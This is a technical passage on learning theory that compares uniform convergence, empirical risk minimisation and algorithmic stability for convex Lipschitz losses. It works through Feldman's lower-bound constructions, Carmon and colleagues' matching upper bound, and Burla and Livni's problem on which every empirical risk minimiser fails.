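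Feldman's version of the estimate has the form 2^(−cnε²) for a constant c, and shows that uniform convergence fails for all n up to d/(6cε²). His theorem concerns parameters whose population risk exceeds their empirical risk, as here, but his proof treats packing vectors whose empirical risk is the higher of the two. The same estimate holds in both cases because heads and tails are equally likely, so K_u has the same distribution as n − K_u. Vapnik's one-sided uniform convergence concerns the direction stated in the theorem.

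For d = 600, the packing has at least 2¹⁰⁰ vectors. The table compares the gap at a packing vector fixed in advance with the largest gap among 2¹⁰⁰ packing vectors, computed from the binomial distribution.

| Examples n | 1/√n | Standard deviation of the gap at one vector | Typical largest gap over 2¹⁰⁰ vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.029 |
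| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0008 | 0.009 |

With 10,000 examples, a typical packing vector belongs to about 5,000 of the sampled sets, give or take 50. The least frequent of the 2¹⁰⁰ vectors belongs to only about 4,425, so its empirical risk is about 0.721, while its population risk is 0.75. This gap of 0.029 is about three times 1/√n. With its explicit constants, the proof guarantees a gap of 0.015.

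The factor of three is small because d is only 600. If we multiply both d and n by 100, the largest gap stays at 0.029 but 1/√n falls to 0.001. In *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Feldman and Vondrak (2018) compare the √(d/n) lower bound with the excess risk of order 1/√n that stochastic gradient descent achieves on the same class of problems. They say such disparities arise because uniform convergence largely ignores how an algorithm's output depends on the data.

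When n falls below order d, the lower bound stops growing as √(d/n) and levels off at a constant, because no packing vector can have a gap above 1/4. A vector u reaches this gap when it belongs to none of the sampled sets. By the calculation used for unseen coordinates, at least one of the 2^(d/6) vectors does so with probability above 0.63 when n ≤ d/6 (the first row of the table is the borderline case). Any vector that belongs to none of the sampled sets also minimises F_S, which is how the construction applies to ERM.

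The lower bound so far has no term for the failure probability δ. Cheng and colleagues add one by combining Feldman's theorem with the biased-coin problem, which needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples. Since a sample must be large enough for both problems, uniform convergence for convex Lipschitz losses on the unit ball has

n_UC(ε) of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

with upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor.

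### Why convexity does not help

A convex function on a Euclidean ball can have isolated peaks on the surface but not in the interior. Its value at the midpoint of a segment is at most the average of its values at the two ends, so no interior point can be an isolated peak. A point on the surface is never the midpoint of a segment in the ball, so this restriction does not apply there.

The cap around a packing vector u is the set of points w in the ball with ⟨u, w⟩ > 1/2. Adding u to V raises the loss only on this cap, which contains no other packing vector. We can therefore choose independently whether to raise the loss at each of the 2^(d/6) packing vectors, and the resulting function is still convex because it is a maximum of affine functions. The number of such caps that fit around the ball is small in low dimensions but grows exponentially with d.

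Feldman concluded that convexity does not reduce the worst-case sample size for uniform convergence or for ERM. This still holds for uniform convergence, but Carmon and colleagues later showed that convexity does reduce the worst-case sample size for ERM.

Learning theory measures this kind of freedom by the fat-shattering dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. Alon and colleagues define it at a scale γ > 0. In the notation used here, examples z₁, …, zₘ are shattered at that scale if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for each of the 2ᵐ ways to label the examples high or low, some parameter w has loss at least rᵢ + γ/2 on every zᵢ labelled high and at most rᵢ − γ/2 on every zᵢ labelled low. The dimension is the largest number of examples that can be shattered.

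Feldman's losses have a fat-shattering dimension of at least m = ⌊d/6⌋ at scale 1/2. To show this, we give each of 2ᵐ packing vectors a different string of m bits and let Vᵢ be the set of those whose i-th bit is 1. The loss on Vᵢ at a packing vector is 1 if the vector's i-th bit is 1 and 1/2 if it is 0. With every threshold at 3/4, the 2ᵐ packing vectors therefore produce all 2ᵐ labellings of V₁, …, Vₘ.

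The fat-shattering dimension also cannot be much larger than d for any 1-Lipschitz losses on the ball. If m examples are shattered, each of the 2ᵐ labellings has its own parameter. Any two of these parameters differ in loss by at least γ on some example, so they are at least γ apart. The volume argument used for nets then gives 2ᵐ ≤ (1 + 2/γ)^d. At scale 1/2 this means m ≤ 2.33d.

In binary classification, no algorithm can learn a class with a large shattered set from a small sample. Here, an algorithm can succeed despite the shattering by outputting the origin, which has a loss of 1/2, the lowest possible, on every example. The algorithm therefore does not need to know which packing vectors future examples will contain.

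Alon and colleagues prove that, for any class of functions with values between −1 and 1 and fat-shattering dimension D at scale γ, on the order of (D + log(1/δ))/ε² examples bring the largest gap below γ + ε. Earlier results either had the same sample size with a larger error, Cγ + ε for a constant C above 1, or had the same error with extra logarithms in the sample size. Because the theorem uses a single scale, a small error requires a small γ, and a logarithm of 1/γ then returns if we use the volume bound on m. Cheng and colleagues avoid this logarithm for Lipschitz losses on a ball by using the size of the nets at every scale.

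Describing V in Feldman's losses takes one bit for each member of U, or at least 2^(d/6) bits. He therefore gave a second construction in which every loss is easy to describe and compute. It uses an error-correcting code that turns a message of k = d/2 bits into a sign vector of length d, so that any two different messages give vectors that differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. These codewords, divided by √d, replace the packing.

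An example is now an index j between 1 and k. Its loss is the maximum of the constant 1 − ρ/2 and the inner products of w with the codewords whose message has a 1 in position j. Here ρ depends on the code but not on d. At the codeword for a message b, the loss is 1 if bⱼ = 1 and 1 − ρ/2 otherwise. Specifying j takes about log₂ d bits, and with a suitable code, computing the loss at any w takes a number of steps proportional to d.

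Feldman uses this construction to study ERM, but it also gives a gap of order √(d/n). Let j be uniformly distributed. The gap at the codeword for b is ρ/2 times the difference between the fraction of the k positions that b marks with a 1 and the fraction of the n sampled indices that fall in those positions. To make the gap large, let b mark exactly the positions that appear less often in the sample than average. When n is larger than k, each position appears about n/k times, with fluctuations of about √(n/k). About half the positions are marked, and each contributes order √(n/k)/n = 1/√(nk) to the difference. Together they contribute order √(k/n), which is order √(d/n) because k = d/2. The gap therefore depends on d even when the losses are simple enough to write down.

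### Linear losses

For linear losses the dependence on dimension disappears. Let f(w, z) = ⟨w, a⟩, where the example z determines a vector a of length at most 1. Write ā for the average of these vectors over the sample and μ for their expectation. Then

F_S(w) − F(w) = ⟨w, ā − μ⟩.

The largest absolute value of this over the unit ball is the length ‖ā − μ‖, which it attains at the unit vector pointing in the direction of ā − μ. When we expand the square of this length, the terms that involve two different examples have expectation zero, because the examples are independent. What remains is

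E‖ā − μ‖² = E‖a − μ‖²/n ≤ 1/n.

The expected largest gap is therefore at most 1/√n in any dimension, even infinite. Replacing one example changes ‖ā − μ‖ by at most 2/n, so a standard concentration inequality bounds the largest gap by (1 + √(2·ln(1/δ)))/√n with probability at least 1 − δ.

The covering argument gives only √(d/n) for the same losses because it ignores how closely the gaps at different parameters are related. A single random vector, ā − μ, determines all of them. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors, the squares of the gaps add up to at most ‖ā − μ‖², whose expectation is at most 1/n. A linear loss can therefore have a gap of order 1/√n in one direction, but not in many perpendicular directions at once. Feldman's losses have a typical gap of 1/(4√n) at each of 2^(d/6) packing vectors. These gaps are independent, and there are so many of them that some are far larger than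 the typical one.

The fat-shattering dimension shows the same contrast. Suppose linear losses shatter m examples with vectors a₁, …, aₘ at scale γ. This means there are thresholds rᵢ such that, for every choice of signs sᵢ = ±1 (+1 for high, −1 for low), some w in the ball satisfies sᵢ(⟨w, aᵢ⟩ − rᵢ) ≥ γ/2 for all i. Summing these inequalities over i and averaging over all choices of signs cancels the thresholds and shows that the average length of s₁a₁ + … + sₘaₘ is at least mγ/2. But that average is at most √m, so m ≤ 4/γ². At scale 1/2, linear losses can therefore shatter at most 16 examples in any dimension, while Feldman's losses shatter at least 100 when d = 600.

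### Generalised linear losses

Few losses of practical interest are linear, but many depend on w only through one inner product. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a problem generalised linear if its loss has the form

f(w, z) = h(⟨w, a⟩, z) + r(w),

where z determines the vector a, and r is the same for every example. In logistic regression with labels y = ±1, for instance, h is ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, a⟩)). The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, a⟩), also has this form. If h changes by at most L times the change in its first argument, and every a has length at most R, then the largest gap over the unit ball is of order LR·√(log(1/δ)/n). The term r(w) cancels from the gap.

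The squared distance in the depot problem is a simple case. Expanding it gives ‖w − z‖² = ‖w‖² − 2⟨w, z⟩ + ‖z‖². The first term is the same for every example, and the last disappears when we subtract the loss at the origin. Only the linear term affects the gap, so the largest gap is 2‖z̄ − E z‖, where z̄ is the average of the known addresses. The expected value of this largest gap is at most 2/√n.

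For a general h, Avetisyan and colleagues point to a proof in two steps, symmetrisation and contraction. Symmetrisation replaces the unknown population risk with something that depends only on a sample. Since F(w) is the expected average loss on a second, independent sample z₁′, …, zₙ′, the expected largest value of F(w) − F_S(w) is at most the expected largest value of

(1/n) · Σᵢ [f(w, zᵢ′) − f(w, zᵢ)].

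Swapping zᵢ and zᵢ′ does not change their joint distribution, so we can multiply each bracket by an independent random sign σᵢ without changing this expectation. Splitting the brackets then shows that the expectation is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, which is the expected largest value over w of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ f(w, zᵢ).

Contraction removes h from this expression. Consider one example and average over its sign, holding the other signs fixed. Let A(w) be the sum of the other terms. The average is half the largest value, over pairs w and w′, of

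A(w) + A(w′) + h(⟨w, a⟩, z) − h(⟨w′, a⟩, z).

The Lipschitz condition on h bounds the difference of the last two terms by L·|⟨w, a⟩ − ⟨w′, a⟩|. Exchanging w and w′ leaves A(w) + A(w′) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. The result is what we would have obtained if the loss on this example had been L·⟨w, a⟩. Repeating the step for each example leaves a linear problem. The largest value of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢ⟨w, aᵢ⟩ over the ball is the length of (1/n)·Σᵢ σᵢaᵢ, which is at most R/√n in expectation. The expected largest value of F(w) − F_S(w) is therefore at most 2LR/√n, and the same argument applies to F_S(w) − F(w).

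The proof works because each example's loss depends on w through a single number, and it does not use convexity of h. But the loss g_V depends on the inner products of w with every vector in V, so contraction in this form does not apply.

*Complexity of Vector-valued Prediction* (Schliserman and Koren, 2024) studies the cases in between. The parameter is a matrix with k rows, which turns a feature vector into k outputs, and the loss is a convex Lipschitz function of those outputs. Classification with k classes has this form. The parameter can be any matrix within distance 1 of a fixed reference matrix, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries.

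With k = 1 this is the generalised linear case, and 1/ε² examples are enough whatever the number of features. For general k, Maurer's contraction inequality for several outputs implies that k/ε² examples are enough for ERM to reach excess risk ε. Schliserman and Koren prove that ERM can need this many, up to logarithmic factors. They adapt Feldman's nearly perpendicular vectors to build losses that shatter on the order of k/ε² examples at a scale of about ε. Magen and Shamir had earlier used perpendicular vectors, as the masked norm does, and obtained a lower bound that grew only with the logarithm of k. When the reference matrix is zero, however, they prove an upper bound that does not depend on k.

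Schliserman and Koren also show how to convert any d-dimensional stochastic convex problem into a prediction problem of this kind with on the order of d outputs. A solution of the prediction problem with excess risk ε gives a solution of the original problem with excess risk of order ε + 1/√n. Supervised prediction with order d outputs therefore contains every convex Lipschitz problem in d dimensions, including Feldman's, whereas with one output, as in logistic regression, it has dimension-independent uniform convergence.

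## How many samples empirical risk minimisation needs

Uniform convergence can fail at a parameter that no ERM would return. In Feldman's problem with 10,000 examples, even the packing vector with the largest gap has an empirical risk of about 0.721, while the origin has 0.5, so ERM never returns that vector. ERM fails only if a parameter with high population risk also minimises the empirical risk.

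### A bad minimiser while n is at most d/6

A packing vector that belongs to none of the sampled sets V₁, …, Vₙ has the lowest possible loss, 1/2, on the whole sample, so it is an exact empirical risk minimiser. Its population risk is 3/4, compared with 1/2 at the origin, so its excess risk is 1/4. Such a vector exists with probability above 0.63 when n ≤ d/6. Feldman used this to prove that ERM needs a sample size proportional to d.

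The change from failure to success is abrupt. With d = 600 and a packing of 2¹⁰⁰ vectors, a bad ERM exists with probability 0.98 at n = 98, 0.63 at n = 100, and below 0.001 at n = 110. Once every packing vector has appeared in some sampled set, every ERM is optimal. An ERM w must have loss 1/2 on each sampled set, so ⟨u, w⟩ ≤ 1/2 for every u in the packing. Therefore w has loss 1/2 on every possible set.

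With 110 examples, every ERM almost certainly has an excess risk of 0, but uniform convergence is still far from holding. Among 2¹⁰⁰ vectors, the least frequent one typically belongs to only two of the 110 sampled sets, which gives it a generalisation gap of about 0.24, close to the maximum of 1/4.

In Feldman's second construction, an example is an index j between 1 and k = d/2, and some ERM fails on every sample of size n ≤ k/2 = d/4. The message with a 0 in every sampled position and a 1 in every other position has a codeword with the lowest possible loss on the whole sample, so that codeword is an ERM. At least half of the k positions are unsampled, and the codeword's loss on each of them is ρ/2 above the minimum, so its excess risk is at least ρ/4.

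### Rare losses and the d/ε lower bound

These bounds concern a constant excess risk. To find how the sample size grows as the target ε shrinks, Feldman changed the probability with which the random set V includes each packing vector, from 1/2 to 2ε, for ε below 1/4. The population risk of every packing vector becomes

F(u) = 1/2 + (2ε)·(1/2) = 1/2 + ε,

so a vector missing from the sample is an ERM with an excess risk of exactly ε. But it is now much easier to miss. The probability that n sets all omit u is (1 − 2ε)ⁿ, which is at least e^(−4εn). Since the packing has at least e^(d/8) members, some vector is missing with probability above 0.63 whenever 4εn ≤ d/8, that is, whenever

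n ≤ d/(32ε).

For d = 600 and ε = 0.01, this guarantees a bad ERM up to n = 1,875. Computing (0.98)ⁿ directly for 2¹⁰⁰ vectors extends the range to about n = 3,400.

The loss has to be rare, because a large loss on a few examples is harder to detect than a small loss on many. We could also reach an excess risk of ε by keeping the probability at 1/2 and raising the floor of the loss from 1/2 to 1 − 2ε, so that each packing vector's loss exceeds the origin's by only 2ε on the sets that contain it. But then half of the examples would reveal that a given vector is bad, and order d examples would again be enough to expose all the packing vectors.

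A lower bound of order 1/ε² holds for every algorithm, including ERM. It comes from the biased-coin problem, which Carmon, Yehudayoff and Livni call a folklore example in *The Sample Complexity of ERM in Euclidean Stochastic Convex Optimization*. With the loss −z·w₁, an ERM sets w₁ to the majority sign in the sample. If that sign is wrong, the excess risk is 4ε. For ε = 0.01 and n = 2,500, the expected sum of the signs is one standard deviation from zero, so the majority is wrong about 16% of the time.

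ERM must handle both problems, so n_ERM(ε) is at least of order d/ε + 1/ε². Feldman left open whether ERM needs the d/ε² examples that uniform convergence needs.

### Why the coins suggest d/ε

The two versions of Feldman's problem, with fair coins and with rare heads, show why ERM might need fewer samples than uniform convergence. Suppose we toss each of 2¹⁰⁰ coins n times. For uniform convergence the hard case is a fair coin, because its frequency of heads fluctuates a lot. A generalisation gap of ε requires a frequency 2ε below one half, which occurs with probability roughly e^(−8ε²n). ERM can choose a coin's vector only if the coin never lands heads, because a single head raises the vector's empirical risk above that of the origin. If the probability of heads is 2ε, the coin never lands heads with probability roughly e^(−2εn).

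The exponent contains ε² for the fair coins and ε for the runs of tails. With 2¹⁰⁰ coins and ε = 0.01, some fair coin is likely to have a frequency 0.02 too low until n passes 80,000. If each coin instead has probability 0.02 of heads, it becomes unlikely after about 3,400 tosses that any of them has landed only tails. At ε = 0.001, the two numbers are more than 8 million and about 35,000.

This comparison does not prove an upper bound, since other problems could be harder for ERM. Suppose the loss of a bad parameter minus that of w⋆ is +1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 and −1 otherwise. This difference has mean ε, but its sample average falls below zero with probability roughly e^(−nε²/2). Exponentially many independent parameters of this kind would make ERM fail until n is of order d/ε². Cheng and colleagues prove that for general Lipschitz losses on the ball, without convexity, every algorithm,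 including ERM, needs order d/ε² examples. An upper bound of order d/ε must therefore use convexity to exclude such parameters.

### The matching upper bound

Carmon and colleagues proved in 2023 that order d/ε + 1/ε² examples are enough for every ERM, up to logarithmic factors. They split each loss into a linear part, which can be negative but causes no dependence on dimension, and a nonnegative remainder, which causes the dependence on dimension. A simplified proof with explicit constants follows.

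For each example z, convexity gives a vector a_z of length at most 1 such that

f(w, z) ≥ f(w⋆, z) + ⟨a_z, w − w⋆⟩ for every w in W.

This vector is a subgradient at w⋆, and if the loss is differentiable there it is the gradient. The right-hand side describes a plane that touches the loss at w⋆ and lies below it everywhere. The height of the loss above the plane is

B(w, z) = f(w, z) − f(w⋆, z) − ⟨a_z, w − w⋆⟩ ≥ 0,

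known as the Bregman divergence. The Lipschitz condition keeps it below 2‖w − w⋆‖, and therefore at most 4.

Write μ for the expectation of a_z and ā for its average over the sample, and write B(w) and B_S(w) for the expectation and the sample average of B(w, z). Then

F(w) − F(w⋆) = ⟨μ, w − w⋆⟩ + B(w),

F_S(w) − F_S(w⋆) = ⟨ā, w − w⋆⟩ + B_S(w).

Since w⋆ minimises F on the ball, first-order optimality means we can choose the subgradients so that ⟨μ, w − w⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every w in W. Both parts of the excess risk are therefore non-negative.

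**The linear part.** An ERM ŵ satisfies F_S(ŵ) ≤ F_S(w⋆), so ⟨ā, ŵ − w⋆⟩ + B_S(ŵ) ≤ 0. Replacing ā by μ changes the inner product by at most 2‖ā − μ‖, because two points of the ball are at most 2 apart. Hence

⟨μ, ŵ − w⋆⟩ + B_S(ŵ) ≤ 2‖ā − μ‖.

By the calculation for linear losses, ‖ā − μ‖ is at most of order 1/√n in any dimension, so an ERM must have a small average divergence on the sample. The remaining step is to show that its expected divergence B(ŵ) is also small.

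**Bernstein's inequality.** Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a random variable, while Bernstein's also uses its variance σ². For an average of n independent variables with range at most 4, it bounds the probability of falling t below the mean by

exp( −nt² / (2σ² + 8t/3) ).

The divergence lies between 0 and 4, so its square is at most four times the divergence itself, and σ² ≤ 4B(w). A parameter with a small expected divergence therefore also has a small variance. Setting t = B(w)/2 gives

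P( B_S(w) ≤ B(w)/2 ) ≤ exp(−n·B(w)/38).

The exponent is proportional to B(w) and not to its square, as for the coin that rarely lands heads.

**A net.** Take a net of radius 1/n, with at most (1 + 2n)^d points, and let

β = (38/n) · [d·ln(1 + 2n) + ln(2/δ)].

By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, every net point v with B(v) ≥ β has B_S(v) ≥ B(v)/2. Moving from w to the nearest net point changes either divergence by at most 2/n, so for all w in the ball

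B(w) ≤ 2B_S(w) + β + 6/n.

**Putting the parts together.** The excess risk of an ERM is ⟨μ, ŵ − w⋆⟩ + B(ŵ). Substituting the last inequality gives at most 2·[⟨μ, ŵ − w⋆⟩ + B_S(ŵ)] + β + 6/n, and the bound on the linear part then gives

F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ≤ 4‖ā − μ‖ + β + 6/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this is at most

4·(1 + √(2·ln(2/δ)))/√n + (38/n)·[d·ln(1 + 2n) + ln(2/δ)] + 6/n,

which is of order 1/√n + d·log n/n.

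Each of the two lower bounds corresponds to one part of this proof. In the biased-coin problem the losses are linear, so the divergence is zero and all the excess risk comes from the difference between ā and μ. In Feldman's problem the losses are flat around the origin, so we can take a_z = 0, and all the excess risk comes from the divergence. No convex Lipschitz problem can be much harder for ERM than these two.

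The proof also covers the imagined parameters whose losses fall randomly above and below that of w⋆. By convexity, f(w, z) can fall below f(w⋆, z) only as far as the tangent plane at w⋆ does. The fluctuations of all these planes come from the single random vector ā − μ, so they cannot be independent across exponentially many parameters.

This argument still covers every parameter at once, and the dimension enters through the union bound over the net. But it controls a different quantity from the generalisation gap. It requires only that B_S(w) is not much less than half of B(w), and B_S(w) can exceed B(w) by any amount. In Feldman's problem with fair coins, a packing vector with an expected divergence of 1/4 and a sample divergence of 0.15 violates uniform convergence to within 0.05 but satisfies this weaker requirement.

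Every ERM therefore does better than uniform convergence guarantees once the sample is large. Because of the constants above, when d = 600 and δ = 1/4 the bound is tighter than the one from the covering argument only when n exceeds about 1.5 million. At n = 100 million, it limits the excess risk to 0.0056, compared with 0.034 from the covering argument.

The proof also covers approximate ERMs. If the empirical risk of a parameter is within α of the minimum, the bound on its excess risk grows by 2α. Avetisyan and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that an optimisation error of order ε is therefore harmless. They give this theorem as the current answer for ERM. Precision matters more when the sample is too small for the theorem to apply. For ERM with a quadratic term added, the survey's dimension-independent guarantee uses about 1/ε² examples but requires an empirical accuracy of ε³/128,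 which is about 8·10⁻⁹ at ε = 0.01.

### The objection that good minimisers also exist

The lower bound shows only that some ERM fails. In Feldman's problem the origin is also an ERM, and its excess risk is 0. The same is true of every point outside the caps around the packing vectors, because losses exceed 1/2 only on those caps. Each cap fits inside a ball of radius √(3/4), whose volume is (3/4)^(d/2) times that of the unit ball. For d = 600 and 2¹⁰⁰ packing vectors, all the caps together fill less than one part in 20 million of the unit ball, so an ERM picked uniformly at random is almost certainly optimal.

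One reply is that an ordinary optimiser doesn't pick at random. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, for instance, constructs a problem in dimension of order n² that leads gradient descent to a bad approximate ERM. But this shows only that one method can fail. A stronger reply needs to show that a bad ERM can be unique in dimension proportional to n, and that it can have lower empirical risk than every good parameter by a margin polynomial in 1/d. Feldman posed both as open questions.

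Burla and Livni answered both questions in 2026. For every n they construct a convex 1-Lipschitz problem in dimension d = 6n for which, with probability at least 1/2, the ERM is unique and its excess risk exceeds a fixed positive constant. The excess risk also exceeds this constant for every approximate ERM whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum. A rule for choosing among minimisers therefore cannot help, and neither can stopping the optimiser slightly early.

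### How to make every minimiser bad

Burla and Livni modify Feldman's problem so that the origin no longer minimises the empirical risk. They add a random linear term to each loss, used only to record the sample, and a convex function that translates the record into a bad codeword. Linear terms alone could not favour a bad codeword, because their average would have to point towards it, and the bad codeword depends on which indices the sample contains. By uniform convergence for linear losses, the average stays close to its expectation in every direction. That expectation is fixed before the sample is drawn, so it cannot point towards all the possible bad codewords.

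An example is an index i, drawn uniformly from 1 to 2n. The parameter has two blocks, w = (c, y), where c has 4n coordinates and y has 2n. An error-correcting code G turns each sign vector s of length 2n into a sign vector of length 4n, which we rescale to length 1. The loss is

f(w, i) = h(c, i) − ⟨y, aᵢ⟩ + max(0, p(c, y)) + (λ_y/2)‖y‖² + (λ/2)‖c‖².

The function h is Feldman's coded loss on the block c, with its floor scaled down to suit a shorter vector. Each of the other terms serves a different purpose.

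- **Recording.** The vector aᵢ has 1/n in every coordinate except the i-th, where it has 1/n − 2. Its expectation is zero, so the linear term vanishes from the population risk. Summed over the sample, coordinate i equals 1 minus twice the number of times that i was drawn. It is 1 for an unseen index and negative for a seen one.
- **Copying.** The term −⟨y, aᵢ⟩ pushes y in the direction of this sum. At the minimum, the signs of y therefore show which indices the sample contains. Write s_S for this sign vector.
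- **Translating.** The function p(c, y) is the largest value, over all sign vectors s, of ⟨s, y⟩/(2n) − γ⟨G(s), c⟩. If γ is small enough, the first part decides which s gives the largest value, and the answer is s_S. What remains is a term −γ⟨G(s_S), c⟩, which rewards c for moving towards the codeword G(s_S).

A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the whole loss is convex. Setting the gradient of F_S to zero gives a unique minimiser with c = (γ/λ)·G(s_S). Since s_S is −1 at every sampled index, h is at its floor on the whole sample. At least half of the 2n indices are unseen, and at each of them h is (γ/λ)·ρ/2 above its floor, where ρ is the constant from the code. The excess risk is therefore at least ργ/(4λ). The origin still minimises the population risk but no longer the empirical risk.

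The exponent 3/2 comes from the condition on γ. At the minimum, each coordinate of y has size at least of order 1/√n, so changing one sign in s lowers ⟨s, y⟩/(2n) by at least order n^(−3/2). γ must be small enough that the codeword part of p does not outweigh this difference, and the proof uses γ = 1/(18n^(3/2)). With λ = 3γ, the excess risk is at least ρ/12. Moving c from 0 to its optimal value lowers the empirical risk by γ²/(2λ) = γ/6, which is also of order n^(−3/2).

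Approximate ERMs also fail, because strong convexity implies that a parameter w with optimisation error α is within √(2α/λ) of the ERM. Since λ is of order n^(−3/2), this distance is a small constant when α is a small enough multiple of n^(−3/2), and w then has most of the ERM's excess risk.

These constants are very small. The loss as written has a Lipschitz constant of up to 7, so we must divide it by 7. Since ρ is below 1/2, the guaranteed excess risk of ρ/84 is less than 0.006. The theorem matters because this excess risk does not shrink as n grows, while a suitable algorithm reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n on the same problem.

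### What strong convexity guarantees when λ is small

Burla and Livni's loss is λ-strongly convex, with λ of order n^(−3/2). The excess risk of an ERM for such losses is at most of order 1/(λn) in any dimension, which here is of order √n. Since the excess risk of their loss cannot exceed 2, this bound is vacuous and does not contradict their result.

For larger λ, the same construction gives a weaker lower bound. When λ is between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni construct a λ-strongly convex, 1-Lipschitz problem in dimension 6n on which the ERM has excess risk of at least order 1/(λn^(3/2)) with probability at least 1/2. The same bound holds for every approximate ERM whose empirical risk is within order 1/(λn³) of the minimum. This lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √n.

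A simpler lower bound covers part of this range. If we add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the biased-coin loss, with λ at most of order 1/√n, every algorithm still has excess risk of order 1/√n on one of the two coins. The table compares the three bounds for n = 10,000, ignoring constants.

| λ | Burla and Livni's lower bound for ERM, 1/(λn^(3/2)) | Lower bound for every algorithm, 1/√n | Upper bound for ERM, 1/(λn) |
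|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The construction therefore proves that ERM is worse than the best algorithm for λ below 1/n, which is 10⁻⁴ here, but does not settle the question for larger λ. At λ = 1/n, the worst case could be anywhere between order 1/√n and a constant. The upper and lower bounds match once λ reaches 1/√n, and Burla and Livni state that 1/(λn) is the exact order from that value upward.

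### The accuracies between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2)

At accuracy 1/(2√n), every problem has at least one approximate ERM with excess risk of order 1/√n, though many others may be bad. Minimising the empirical risk plus (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/√n, gives such a parameter. The added term is at most λ/2 on the ball, so the parameter's empirical risk is within 1/(2√n) of the minimum, and its excess risk follows from the bound for strongly convex losses. The failure of all approximate ERMs therefore cannot extend to this accuracy.

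For n = 10,000, the two accuracies are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², up to constants. At accuracies below the smaller one, there are problems on which every approximate ERM generalises poorly. At accuracies above the larger one, some approximate ERM always generalises well, but the algorithm has to find it. Burla and Livni leave open whether there are problems on which every approximate ERM fails at accuracies in between. Their construction does not cover these accuracies because γ, and therefore the bad minimiser's advantage, can be at most of order n^(−3/2).

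Burla and Livni still list the factor of √n for strongly convex losses as an open problem in the slides for their talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They also ask whether every ERM can fail when the losses are smooth, meaning that their gradients change gradually. Feldman had already shown that some ERM can fail on a smooth problem in dimension proportional to n, but the origin is also a good minimiser for that problem, as it is for his original one.

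## Stability: a guarantee that belongs to the algorithm

Minimising the empirical risk plus a small quadratic penalty gives a parameter with excess risk of order 1/√n, even on Burla and Livni's problem, where the exact ERM and everything very close to it fail. The penalty makes the algorithm more stable, meaning that its output depends less on any single training example. Uniform convergence cannot explain the improvement, because the penalty does not change the generalisation gap at any parameter.

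Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trace the use of stability in learning theory to Rogers and Wagner's 1978 study of the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new point by a vote among the k closest training points. Uniform convergence does not help in analysing this rule, because the rule can output classifiers of unlimited complexity.

### Two definitions of stability

Write A(S) for the parameter that an algorithm A outputs on the sample S. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample that has zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ and otherwise equals S. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced the strongest common definition in 2002. The algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter γ if

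|f(A(S), z) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ γ

for every sample S, every position i, every replacement zᵢ′ and every test example z. The definition compares losses, so the parameter itself may move a long way if no loss changes much. It does not involve the distribution D.

Average replace-one stability is weaker. Here the replacements are fresh draws from D, and only the average effect matters:

| (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − f(A(S), zᵢ) ] | ≤ γ.

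Each term compares the loss on example zᵢ after training without it with the loss on zᵢ after training with it. Uniform stability implies average stability with the same γ. The converse fails because positive and negative effects can cancel in the average.

### The expected gap equals the effect of replacing one example

The quantity inside the absolute value is exactly the expected generalisation gap:

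E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) · Σᵢ E[ f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − f(A(S), zᵢ) ].

To prove this, fix i. The algorithm does not use zᵢ to compute A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), so the two are independent and E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) = E F(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)). Since S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ have the same distribution, this equals E F(A(S)). This holds for every i, so the average over i is also E F(A(S)). The remaining terms, f(A(S), zᵢ), average to F_S(A(S)) by the definition of empirical risk.

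The proof does not use convexity or the Lipschitz condition, and the identity is exact. The only parameters in the identity are outputs of the algorithm. A packing vector in Feldman's problem may have a large gap, but it affects the right-hand side only if the algorithm outputs it.

The masked norm in infinite dimensions shows the difference. With x = 0 and fair-coin masks, consider an ERM that outputs the basis vector of an unseen coordinate. Its loss on zᵢ is 0 when zᵢ is in the sample. When we replace zᵢ, the ERM chooses a coordinate that is unseen in the new sample, and the mask in zᵢ hides that coordinate with probability 1/2. The average effect of a replacement is therefore 1/2, which is the generalisation gap computed earlier. An algorithm that always outputs the origin has an average effect of 0 on the same problem, although uniform convergence fails there whichever algorithm we use.

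Since the expected excess risk of an ERM is at most its expected generalisation gap, a γ-stable ERM has expected excess risk at most γ. For a γ-stable algorithm whose empirical risk is on average within α of the minimum, the bound becomes γ + α. Both terms matter, because an algorithm that ignores the data has γ = 0 but can have a large α.

A small expected gap could in principle hide large gaps of opposite signs. For an exact ERM ŵ this cannot happen, because F(ŵ) ≥ F(w⋆) and F_S(ŵ) ≤ F_S(w⋆), so

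F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) ≥ F(w⋆) − F_S(w⋆).

The right-hand side is the gap at a parameter fixed before sampling, and its typical size is 1/√n. For losses between −1 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deduce that the expected absolute gap of a γ-stable ERM is at most γ + 2/√n.

### Why strong convexity makes ERM stable

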